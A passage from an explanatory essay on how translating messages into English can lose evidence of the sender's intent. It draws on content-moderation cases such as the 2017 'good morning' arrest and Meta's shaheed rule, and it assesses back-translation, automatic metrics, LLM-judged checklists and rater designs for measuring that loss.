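Tamkin and colleagues also mention two studies of other companies' chatbots. One sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into 25 categories of use, and the other identified 66 common uses in 10,000 ChatGPT conversations. A category of use is closer to a topic than to a goal.

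Anthropic also uses Clio to find people who break its rules, and has banned a network of automated accounts that were producing spam. To do this, a few authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts and read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups alone. A misleading summary could still keep a conversation from reaching these staff, or bring a harmless one to their attention.

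### An arrest over "good morning"

Police and social media companies have acted on mistaken readings of single messages. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post in which he wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*, reported that officers had relied on an automatic translation and thought he was planning an attack.

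The man posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, captioned with the greeting. Facebook's software translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Officers concluded that he was inciting violence and arrested him. According to the newspaper Haaretz, as summarised by Gizmodo Australia, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and police released him after several hours. Police confirmed the mistaken arrest and the release, but Ynetnews reported that they would neither confirm nor deny Haaretz's other details.

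If those details are right, the officers' inference was reasonable given the translation, since a man who writes "attack them" beside a picture of heavy machinery might well be making a threat. The translation was wrong, and nobody checked it against the Arabic. The officers could read the translation in Hebrew, so English may have played no part, but a police force that relied on English translations could make the same mistake.

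Translation software has improved greatly since 2017, so this error is less likely today. But models can still reverse a speaker's meaning, as Qwen3 did with the Malayalam speaker's "Don't come here".

### When moderators treat a phrase as its literal English equivalent

Mistakes of this kind don't require a bad translation. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has examined three phrases whose usual English versions are defensible but misleading:

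| Phrase | Usual English version | How Meta judged it | How the Board interpreted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic: *shaheed*, used of someone on Meta's list of dangerous people | "Martyr" | Praise | Often neutral, for example in news reports |
| Farsi: *marg bar Khamenei* | "Death to Khamenei" | A threat | A slogan meaning "down with Khamenei" |
| Burmese: *ta-yote*, with a swear word | "Chinese" | An attack on Chinese people | Criticism of the Chinese state |

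Meta based its rule for the Arabic word *shaheed* on the English word "martyr", according to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024). Calling someone a martyr in English usually expresses approval, so whenever a post used *shaheed* for someone Meta had designated as dangerous, Meta treated it as praise and removed the post. But Arabic speakers also use the word for people who die in accidents or natural disasters, and some Muslim communities use it as a name. Meta acknowledged that "martyr" isn't an adequate translation, and said that *shaheed* probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

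Under this rule, a moderator who read Arabic perfectly and saw that a news report was neutral would still have had to remove it. An English translation can therefore distort judgements of intent even when everyone who handles a message reads the original.

Meta had the rule because some people use the word to glorify killers, and a writer's intent is hard to judge from one post, especially when moderators have to review so many. The Board recommended looking for other evidence in the post: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an attack on Meta's list. Without any of these, Meta should leave the post up unless it breaks another rule. Meta accepted this in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024) after trying it on real posts, and has since changed its policy.

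A content moderator took the Farsi slogan literally. In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon criticising Iran's leader and its compulsory hijab laws, with a caption that included the slogan. According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), the moderator removed the post as a threat, and Meta restricted the user's account for up to 30 days. An automated system then closed the user's appeal without human review. Meta restored the post more than a month after it first appeared, when the official hijab day it anticipated had already passed.

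The right English version depends on what the writer means, so a translator couldn't have solved this by always writing "down with". The Board points out that *marg bar Salman Rushdie* is different, because Iran's leadership called for Rushdie's death and people have tried to kill him.

### Mistakes by people who read the original

The Burmese case shows that reading a message in the original language isn't always enough to infer the writer's goal. In April 2021, a user in Myanmar proposed ways to cut off money to the military, which had just seized power, and swore about China's treatment of Hong Kong. Burmese uses the same word for the Chinese state and Chinese people. According to the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot*, four reviewers from Meta's Burmese-language team judged the post or a shared copy of it to be hate speech.

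The Board consulted two Burmese translators, and neither doubted that the word meant the state here. About half a million people had viewed the post and nobody had reported it, although that is weaker evidence. The reviewers had the same Burmese text as the translators, so cues lost in translation can't explain their mistake. Meta's internal policy probably contributed, because it treated the phrase as an insult to people unless the writer made clear that they meant only the country.

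Dialects cause similar problems. At Meta's request, the consultancy BSR (2022) reviewed how the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more content per speaker in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta also seemed to miss more harmful posts in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

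BSR gave Meta two possible causes of the wrongful removals in Arabic to investigate. The classifier may have been less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Because Meta trained the classifier on reviewers' decisions, the classifier could have learned their mistakes. Neither cause involves English, and translating the posts well would have required the same knowledge of the dialect that the reviewers may have lacked.

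In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, a Meta system has directed Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no figures showing whether it has.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

Cases like these show that mistaken readings lead to real decisions, and they help explain how. They don't show how common the mistakes are, because each case became known only after somebody noticed and complained. Ten known mistakes could come from a thousand decisions or ten million. Counting news reports doesn't help either, because one mistake can produce many reports. The AI Incident Database lists 26 about the "good morning" arrest.

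Some translation mistakes are also much less likely to be discovered than others. A man arrested for saying good morning will protest. If software instead translates a threat as a greeting, police have no reason to act and the writer has no reason to complain. A collection of known cases will therefore contain too few harmful messages that were mistranslated as harmless.

Even with access to Meta's internal figures, BSR concluded that there was no "ground truth" for how much content the company should have removed, because nobody knew how many posts in each country broke the rules. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for dangerous people and organisations in a form that allows comparison between languages. Meta replied in 2024 that it didn't expect to share such figures.

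The best available figure comes from Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), which reports that the Board's data team found that after the *shaheed* rule changed, the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5%. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, but people may also have used the word more because of events in the news. The figure leaves out posts with smaller audiences and doesn't show how many of the removed posts were meant as praise.

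The cases can't show whether direct reading would generally lead to better decisions either. Direct reading would almost certainly have prevented the 2017 arrest, because any Arabic speaker would have understood "good morning", but it didn't prevent the removal of the Burmese post. In *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) found that automated systems, including those for content moderation, work far better in English than in other languages. This could be a reason to translate messages for a weak model, but current models read many languages much better than the systems of 2023 did.

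## Ways to check what a translation lost

When a translator has only a message and its context to work from, the English can't contain more evidence about the sender's goal than they do. If G is the goal, M the message, C the context and T the translation, then

I(G; T, C) ≤ I(G; M, C)

where I is the amount by which the items after the semicolon reduce uncertainty about the goal. A translator can get past this limit only by knowing something else about the sender, such as what she said in private. Knowing how Hindi speakers hint doesn't count, because it only helps the translator interpret evidence that is already there.

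In an invented example, half of the tenants who write to their landlord about a cold flat want to request a repair, and the other half just want to complain. Their language has two verb forms. Form A appears in 90% of the requests and 20% of the complaints, and form B appears in the rest. English has a single form for both, so translating a message into English removes its only evidence of what the tenant wants.

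An ideal reader of the originals would interpret form A as a request and form B as a complaint. This reader would be right about 90% of the requests and 80% of the complaints, or 85% overall. Given the English, the same reader could only guess. Weaker readers would lose less:

| Reader | Original | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the verb form | 85% | 50% |
| Uses it for half of the messages and guesses the rest | 67.5% | 50% |
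| Ignores it | 50% | 50% |

Comparing a model's scores on the original and the translation can miss information that the translation lost, because it only measures how the translation affects that model. For example, a model that ignores the verb form scores 50% on both texts, so the comparison would show no loss even though the translation removed all the evidence. The two-by-two experiment described earlier would have the same problem if its model ignored the verb form.

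One simple check is to translate two messages that differ only in the verb form. If the translations are identical, no reader, however skilled, can recover the form from them. Fu and colleagues found this loss when "could you" and "can you" produced the same Chinese sentence. But the check only works for cues that somebody has thought to test.

### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating the English back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. A program can do this for thousands of messages, and a person who knows no English can judge the result.

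Translating a text back into its original language can reveal serious mistakes. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this method on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A program translated the English back into Pali and ranked the translations by how much of the original wording was missing. The 600 with the most missing wording included 67% of the translations that a panel had judged to contain major errors, whereas a random 600 would have included about 20%. Only 23% of the 600 had a major error, though. The researchers had also deliberately filled the sample with risky passages, which made the errors easier to rank.

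Back-translation is much less reliable for cues that English lacks. The respectful Korean question *Siksa hasyeosseoyo?* and the familiar *Bap meogeosseo?* both become "Have you eaten?" in English. If a program uses the respectful form by default when it translates into Korean, the respectful question comes back word for word, so the translation looks perfect even though the English lost the respect. The familiar question comes back changed, although its English translation was no worse.

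Similarly, the English lost the form in every one of the landlord's messages, but a program that always chose form A would still return 55% of them unchanged, because 55% had form A originally.

Researchers have long known about this kind of repair. According to the review of earlier work in *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a bad translation of "tit for tat" could come back as perfect English. Later studies found that round-trip scores matched human ratings fairly well for comparing whole translation systems, but only weakly for single sentences. An analyst who wants to know what one sender meant needs the check to work on single sentences.

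The review also describes two studies of people using back-translation. In one, back-translation made 52 users more confident in their translations but did not improve the translations. In the other, conducted with physicians, it exposed a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. Back-translation is better suited to checking content, such as a medication instruction, than tone.

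Deliberately ambiguous sentences are also difficult to check with round-trip translation. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of models' language skills, excludes them because a translator usually has to choose one meaning.

### A round-trip test of recent models

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, are more optimistic about the method. They took 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each, such as Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, and then back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared the first and last versions and deducted points for errors. These are the percentages of texts that scored at least 80, the usual pass mark:

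| What the text tests | Average of 22 model versions | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 61.5 | 87.5 |
| Implied content | 54.0 | 86.9 |
| Speech acts and speaker's intent | 60.2 | 88.5 |
| Politeness and social fit | 56.4 | 89.7 |
| Slang and informal language | 30.8 | 80.3 |

Gemini did about as well on intent and politeness as on basic meaning. This is encouraging, but all the texts started in English, so the test measured only how well cues that English can express survive translation through other languages. Cues such as Korean verb endings, and what happens to them in translation into English, were outside its scope.

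Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge that an intermediate translation can have the wrong level of formality without this showing in the final English. To see how much such problems matter, they ran 60 harder sentences through the same chains. The average pass rate was 35% for idioms and 38% for sentences that shift between formal and informal language. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main test, and the researchers conclude that current models have largely overcome the old objections to round-trip translation.

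The rankings are weak evidence for this, because both sets of scores came from round trips and could miss the same errors. The intermediate translations are better evidence, because they show that stronger models often kept awkward wording instead of tidying it up, so it was still visible at the end. But a model can only keep wording that is in its source text. When the English has no verb form to copy, even the most faithful translator has to choose one.

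Round-trip scores also had a reported correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings of models on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The correlation is based on six versions of open models and round trips through one language at a time. Users were rating the chatbots' answers, not whether intent had survived translation.

### Automatic metrics

Automatic metrics score a translation without anyone reading it. BLEU, one of the oldest, measures how many short runs of words the translation shares with a human translation. Newer metrics use neural networks to predict how people would rate a translation, and some need only the original text and the translation being scored.

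Downie and Moorkens (2026) argue in *What do the metrics mean?* that such metrics measure a relationship between two texts and do not account for what the translation is for. Developers first wanted them as a quick way to tell whether a change had improved a system. BLEU could give the English translation of the landlord's messages a perfect score, because the human translation it was compared with would also lack the verb form.

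*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared 11 metrics with human ratings in an unusually wide range of languages, covering 144 combinations of source and target language. People rated translations from 1 to 5 on how well they preserved the meaning, and took off points for the wrong level of formality and for sentences that became confusing in context. The average rank correlation with these ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.32 for BLEU. The best result was 0.52, for the team's own metric, BLASER 3, combined with a check that the output was in the right language.

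Metrics did somewhat better on translations into English. In an earlier comparison that included 17 source languages, BLASER 3 reached 0.65, and two established metrics, MetricX-24 and xCOMET, reached 0.52 and 0.51. At these levels, the metrics are useful for comparing many translations but unreliable for deciding whether a particular one is safe to use.

Alastruey and colleagues also examined individual cases where metrics and people disagreed, using translations between Swedish and English and between Italian and Romanian. The metrics usually gave low scores to invented content and reversed meanings. They did worse with register, context from other sentences, and single important words. In one Swedish dialogue, someone who has left a purse at work asks a colleague to bring it along: "Oh! Sorry, but please take it with you." The machine translation was "Oh! Excuse me, but take it kindly,"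 which follows the Swedish almost word for word but loses the request.

The Swedish translation of "Sorry man, I am going to Shirdi" left out "man", the only sign that the speaker was being informal. People scored the translation very low, but the metrics scored it much higher than the researchers expected. The researchers noticed that register problems were much more obvious in translations out of English, likely because a translator into English can leave out the level of politeness and still produce text that looks like ordinary English.

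Metrics can give a translation a lower score for getting the tone right. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) had models translate English texts into five languages, with and without a description of the audience and purpose. Native speakers scored a sample of 800 translations out of 100, once for meaning and once for how well they suited their purpose. The two scores usually agreed, but differed by more than 20 points for 12% of the translations and 21% of those from conversations. A Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

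Describing the purpose generally improved the translations, according to a model whose ratings the researchers had checked against those of native speakers. But scores from xCOMET and ChrF++, which compares short runs of letters, fell. The two kinds of score differed most often on informal texts. Merx and colleagues used only one native speaker per language, so some of the differences between ratings of meaning and tone may reflect that person's taste.

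*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) measured success more directly, by giving translations to systems that had to use them for a task, such as playing a version of the board game Diplomacy. Scores from a COMET metric correlated only weakly with performance on the tasks.

### Checklists for intent and social fit

Researchers can instead ask specific questions about each translation, as Haznitrama and Oh did in September 2026 with the subtitles described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the checklists and judged the translations. A translation's score is the share of checks that it passed:

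score = checks passed / total checks

The average checklist has about three checks on meaning, six on intent and tone, and seven on social fit. The ten systems scored highest on meaning, lower on intent and tone, and lowest on social fit. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed an average of 90% of all checks, and Tiny Aya, the smallest of the language models, passed 44%.

Haznitrama and Oh's study gives the clearest evidence that a translation can score well on a metric and still lose tone. They looked at the quarter of Gemini's translations that each of four metrics scored highest. Depending on the metric, 10% to 12% of these passed at most 60% of their checks. The metrics also gave low scores to good translations. Of the quarter each metric scored lowest, 62% to 70% passed at least 90% of their checks.

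In one example, a woman speaking informal Korean tells a friend that she is sorry but doesn't believe in such things. Gemini translated this into formal Arabic, which removed the closeness between the friends, and used grammatical forms for a male speaker. One metric ranked the translation in its top quarter, and two others found no errors.

When Haznitrama and Oh combined the outputs of all ten systems, the metrics' correlations with the checklist scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.53. Within the outputs of each of the two strongest systems, they were close to zero. The metrics were useful for distinguishing poor systems from good ones, but were little help in finding translations where a good system had lost the speaker's tone.

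### Whether the judge is reliable

All of this depends on Gemini's judgement, which Haznitrama and Oh tested. When they reworded a check without changing its meaning, Gemini's verdict changed only 2% of the time. When they reversed the checks so that "no" became the right answer, its accuracy fell by 6 points. They rejected DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge because its accuracy fell by 58 points on the same test. Gemini detected 81% of the faults they deliberately added to translations, though it detected social faults less reliably than mistakes in meaning. It didn't appear to favour its own translations.

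Gemini's agreement with people is less reassuring, because a judge that passed every check might have agreed with them at least as often. Gemini agreed with native speakers on 75% of the checks they reviewed, but in the three languages with published figures, most annotators passed about 80% of the checks. Pairs of native speakers in those languages agreed with each other 69% to 77% of the time, about as often as Gemini agreed with native speakers.

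Gemini was also stricter than the native speakers. Haznitrama and Oh estimate that it scored translations 12 to 19 points too low in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali, and 2 points too low in Arabic. Some translations that Gemini failed despite good metric scores may therefore have been acceptable, and the true share of hidden failures may be below 10%. But the native speakers saw only the translations, so they may have passed some that had lost something from the original.

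A checklist also misses any cue that its author overlooked. If Gemini hadn't learned that form A suggests a request, its checklist would omit the verb form, and every translation of the landlord's messages could get full marks. People who know the language would have to write or extend the checklist to prevent this.

The scores also depend on the translator's instructions. In the experiment described earlier, fuller instructions raised the pass rate by about 15 points. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the target language can't express what is missing, because the same system might have preserved it with a better prompt.

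None of the study's 12 translation directions involved English, and the checks would have to change for translations into English. "Does the translation use a polite verb ending?" makes sense for Korean, but every English translation would fail that check because English has no such endings. A better check would be whether an English reader could tell that the speaker was being respectful. A translator could convey this with "sir" or a note in brackets.

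### Who decides what the sender wanted

To measure how often translation leads readers to the wrong goal, researchers need to know what the sender actually wanted. Collections of messages rarely record this, so annotators usually read each message and decide what the sender probably wanted, and the researchers treat the majority answer as correct.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, tested this practice for emotions, without translation. In their study, 123 people in the United States submitted 729 of their own social media posts and selected the emotions each one expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people labelled each post, as did five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

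Agreement with the authors was poor, with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. The average F1 score was 0.32 for annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, 0.28 for annotators who differed in at least two of these, and 0.40 for the models. A model scored against annotators' labels could therefore be marked wrong for agreeing with the author.

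Goals may be easier to identify than emotions, especially when a message asks for something. The long list of overlapping emotions also made exact agreement difficult, and the writers chose their labels up to a year after posting. But the study shows that asking other readers, even those who share the writer's language and background, can be a poor substitute for asking the writer.

Translation makes the problem worse if the annotators read only English. Suppose they interpret every message the landlord receives as a request, because a tenant who mentions a cold flat usually wants it fixed. A model that does the same would score 100%, although both the model and the annotators would be wrong about half of the tenants. No one reading the English would suspect an error, because the sentences seem complete without the missing verb form.

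Haznitrama and Oh's annotators had a similar difficulty because they hadn't seen the original. They needed to know it to judge the translation on 18% to 43% of the kinds of check, depending on the language. They marked 8% to 17% of the checks as "unsure".

### Bilingual raters

The most direct way to find lost cues is to have someone who reads both languages compare the two texts, provided that person knows to look for them. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors, has separate categories for forms of address and for discourse markers, which are small words that guide a conversation. In one of its examples, a speaker uses the Arabic *wallah*, literally an oath, just to add emphasis or soften a statement, and a model translates it as "God willing". *From Words to Worlds* (2026) has a category for changes in politeness or social relations, and another for translations that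 replace something culturally specific with a generic expression.

Clear instructions about register can also make raters more consistent. Across 14 translation directions, Alastruey and colleagues found that average agreement between raters was 0.80 (1 is perfect) with such instructions, compared with 0.57 with an older version that didn't mention register or context. For Russian into English, however, agreement fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The new instructions lowered scores most when the speaker was addressing someone of higher status.

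The main weakness is that bilingual raters, like the *VakyArth* raters, know what each message means before they judge its translation, so they may find a hint in the English that no English reader would notice. They can also be hard to recruit. Haznitrama and Oh couldn't find people fluent in both languages for all 12 of their translation directions, so their annotators saw only the translations.

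### Separate readers for each text

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by having one group label the sender's goal in the originals and another label it in the translations, without either group seeing the other text. If most Hindi readers think a mother is giving an order and most English readers think she is asking about the date, the translation has probably changed how people interpret her. This method can catch cues that nobody thought to put on a checklist, because readers only have to say what they think the sender wants.

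Some of the difference between the groups will be ordinary disagreement, since two people can interpret the same Hindi sentence differently. A second group of Hindi readers provides a baseline:

change due to translation = agreement between two groups reading the original − agreement between readers of the original and readers of the translation

If two groups of Hindi readers agree on 80% of messages, and Hindi and English readers agree on 65%, the change is 15 points.

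The groups may differ in their customs as well as in what they read, so an English speaker might misunderstand the mother even with a perfect translation. To separate the effect of customs from that of translation, researchers could recruit bilingual people and randomly choose which version of each message they see. Ideally the study would also include English readers who know no Hindi, because many analysts don't know it either, and bilingual people may guess the original Hindi from the English.

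A translation can reduce agreement between readers by more than it reduces their accuracy. Two ideal readers of the tenants' original messages would always agree, because both would follow the verb form, but each would be wrong 15% of the time. If English readers interpreted every message as a request, they would agree with the ideal readers only on the 55% of messages that use form A. Agreement would fall by 45 points, from 100% to 55%, while accuracy would fall by 35, from 85% to 50%.

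### Asking the sender

Usually only the sender can say whether readers inferred the goal correctly. Researchers could ask people for messages they recently sent, what they wanted from each one, and why they worded it that way. One group of readers would infer the goals from the originals and another from the translations, and the researchers would score both groups against the senders' answers. In the landlord example, this method would correctly show a fall from 85% to 50%, as long as the first group knew how to use the verb form as a clue.

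The senders' answers would also show which messages nobody could have understood. Even the best reader of the tenants' messages misjudges 15% of them, and a study without senders would count these misreadings as correct whenever the readers agreed with one another. The translator isn't at fault when a message couldn't have been understood, because the original didn't contain enough evidence either.

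People don't always report their goals honestly, or even know them. Someone who wants praise may say they wanted feedback, and the defendant who mentions taking his mother to the hospital won't admit he hoped to mislead the jury. Asking soon after the message was sent would reduce memory errors but not embarrassment or deceit.

Researchers can be certain of a writer's goal if they assign it themselves, for example by asking Hindi speakers to write a message to get a relative out of bed. However, the messages may be less natural, because people writing for a study have no relationship to protect and may hint less than they would at home.
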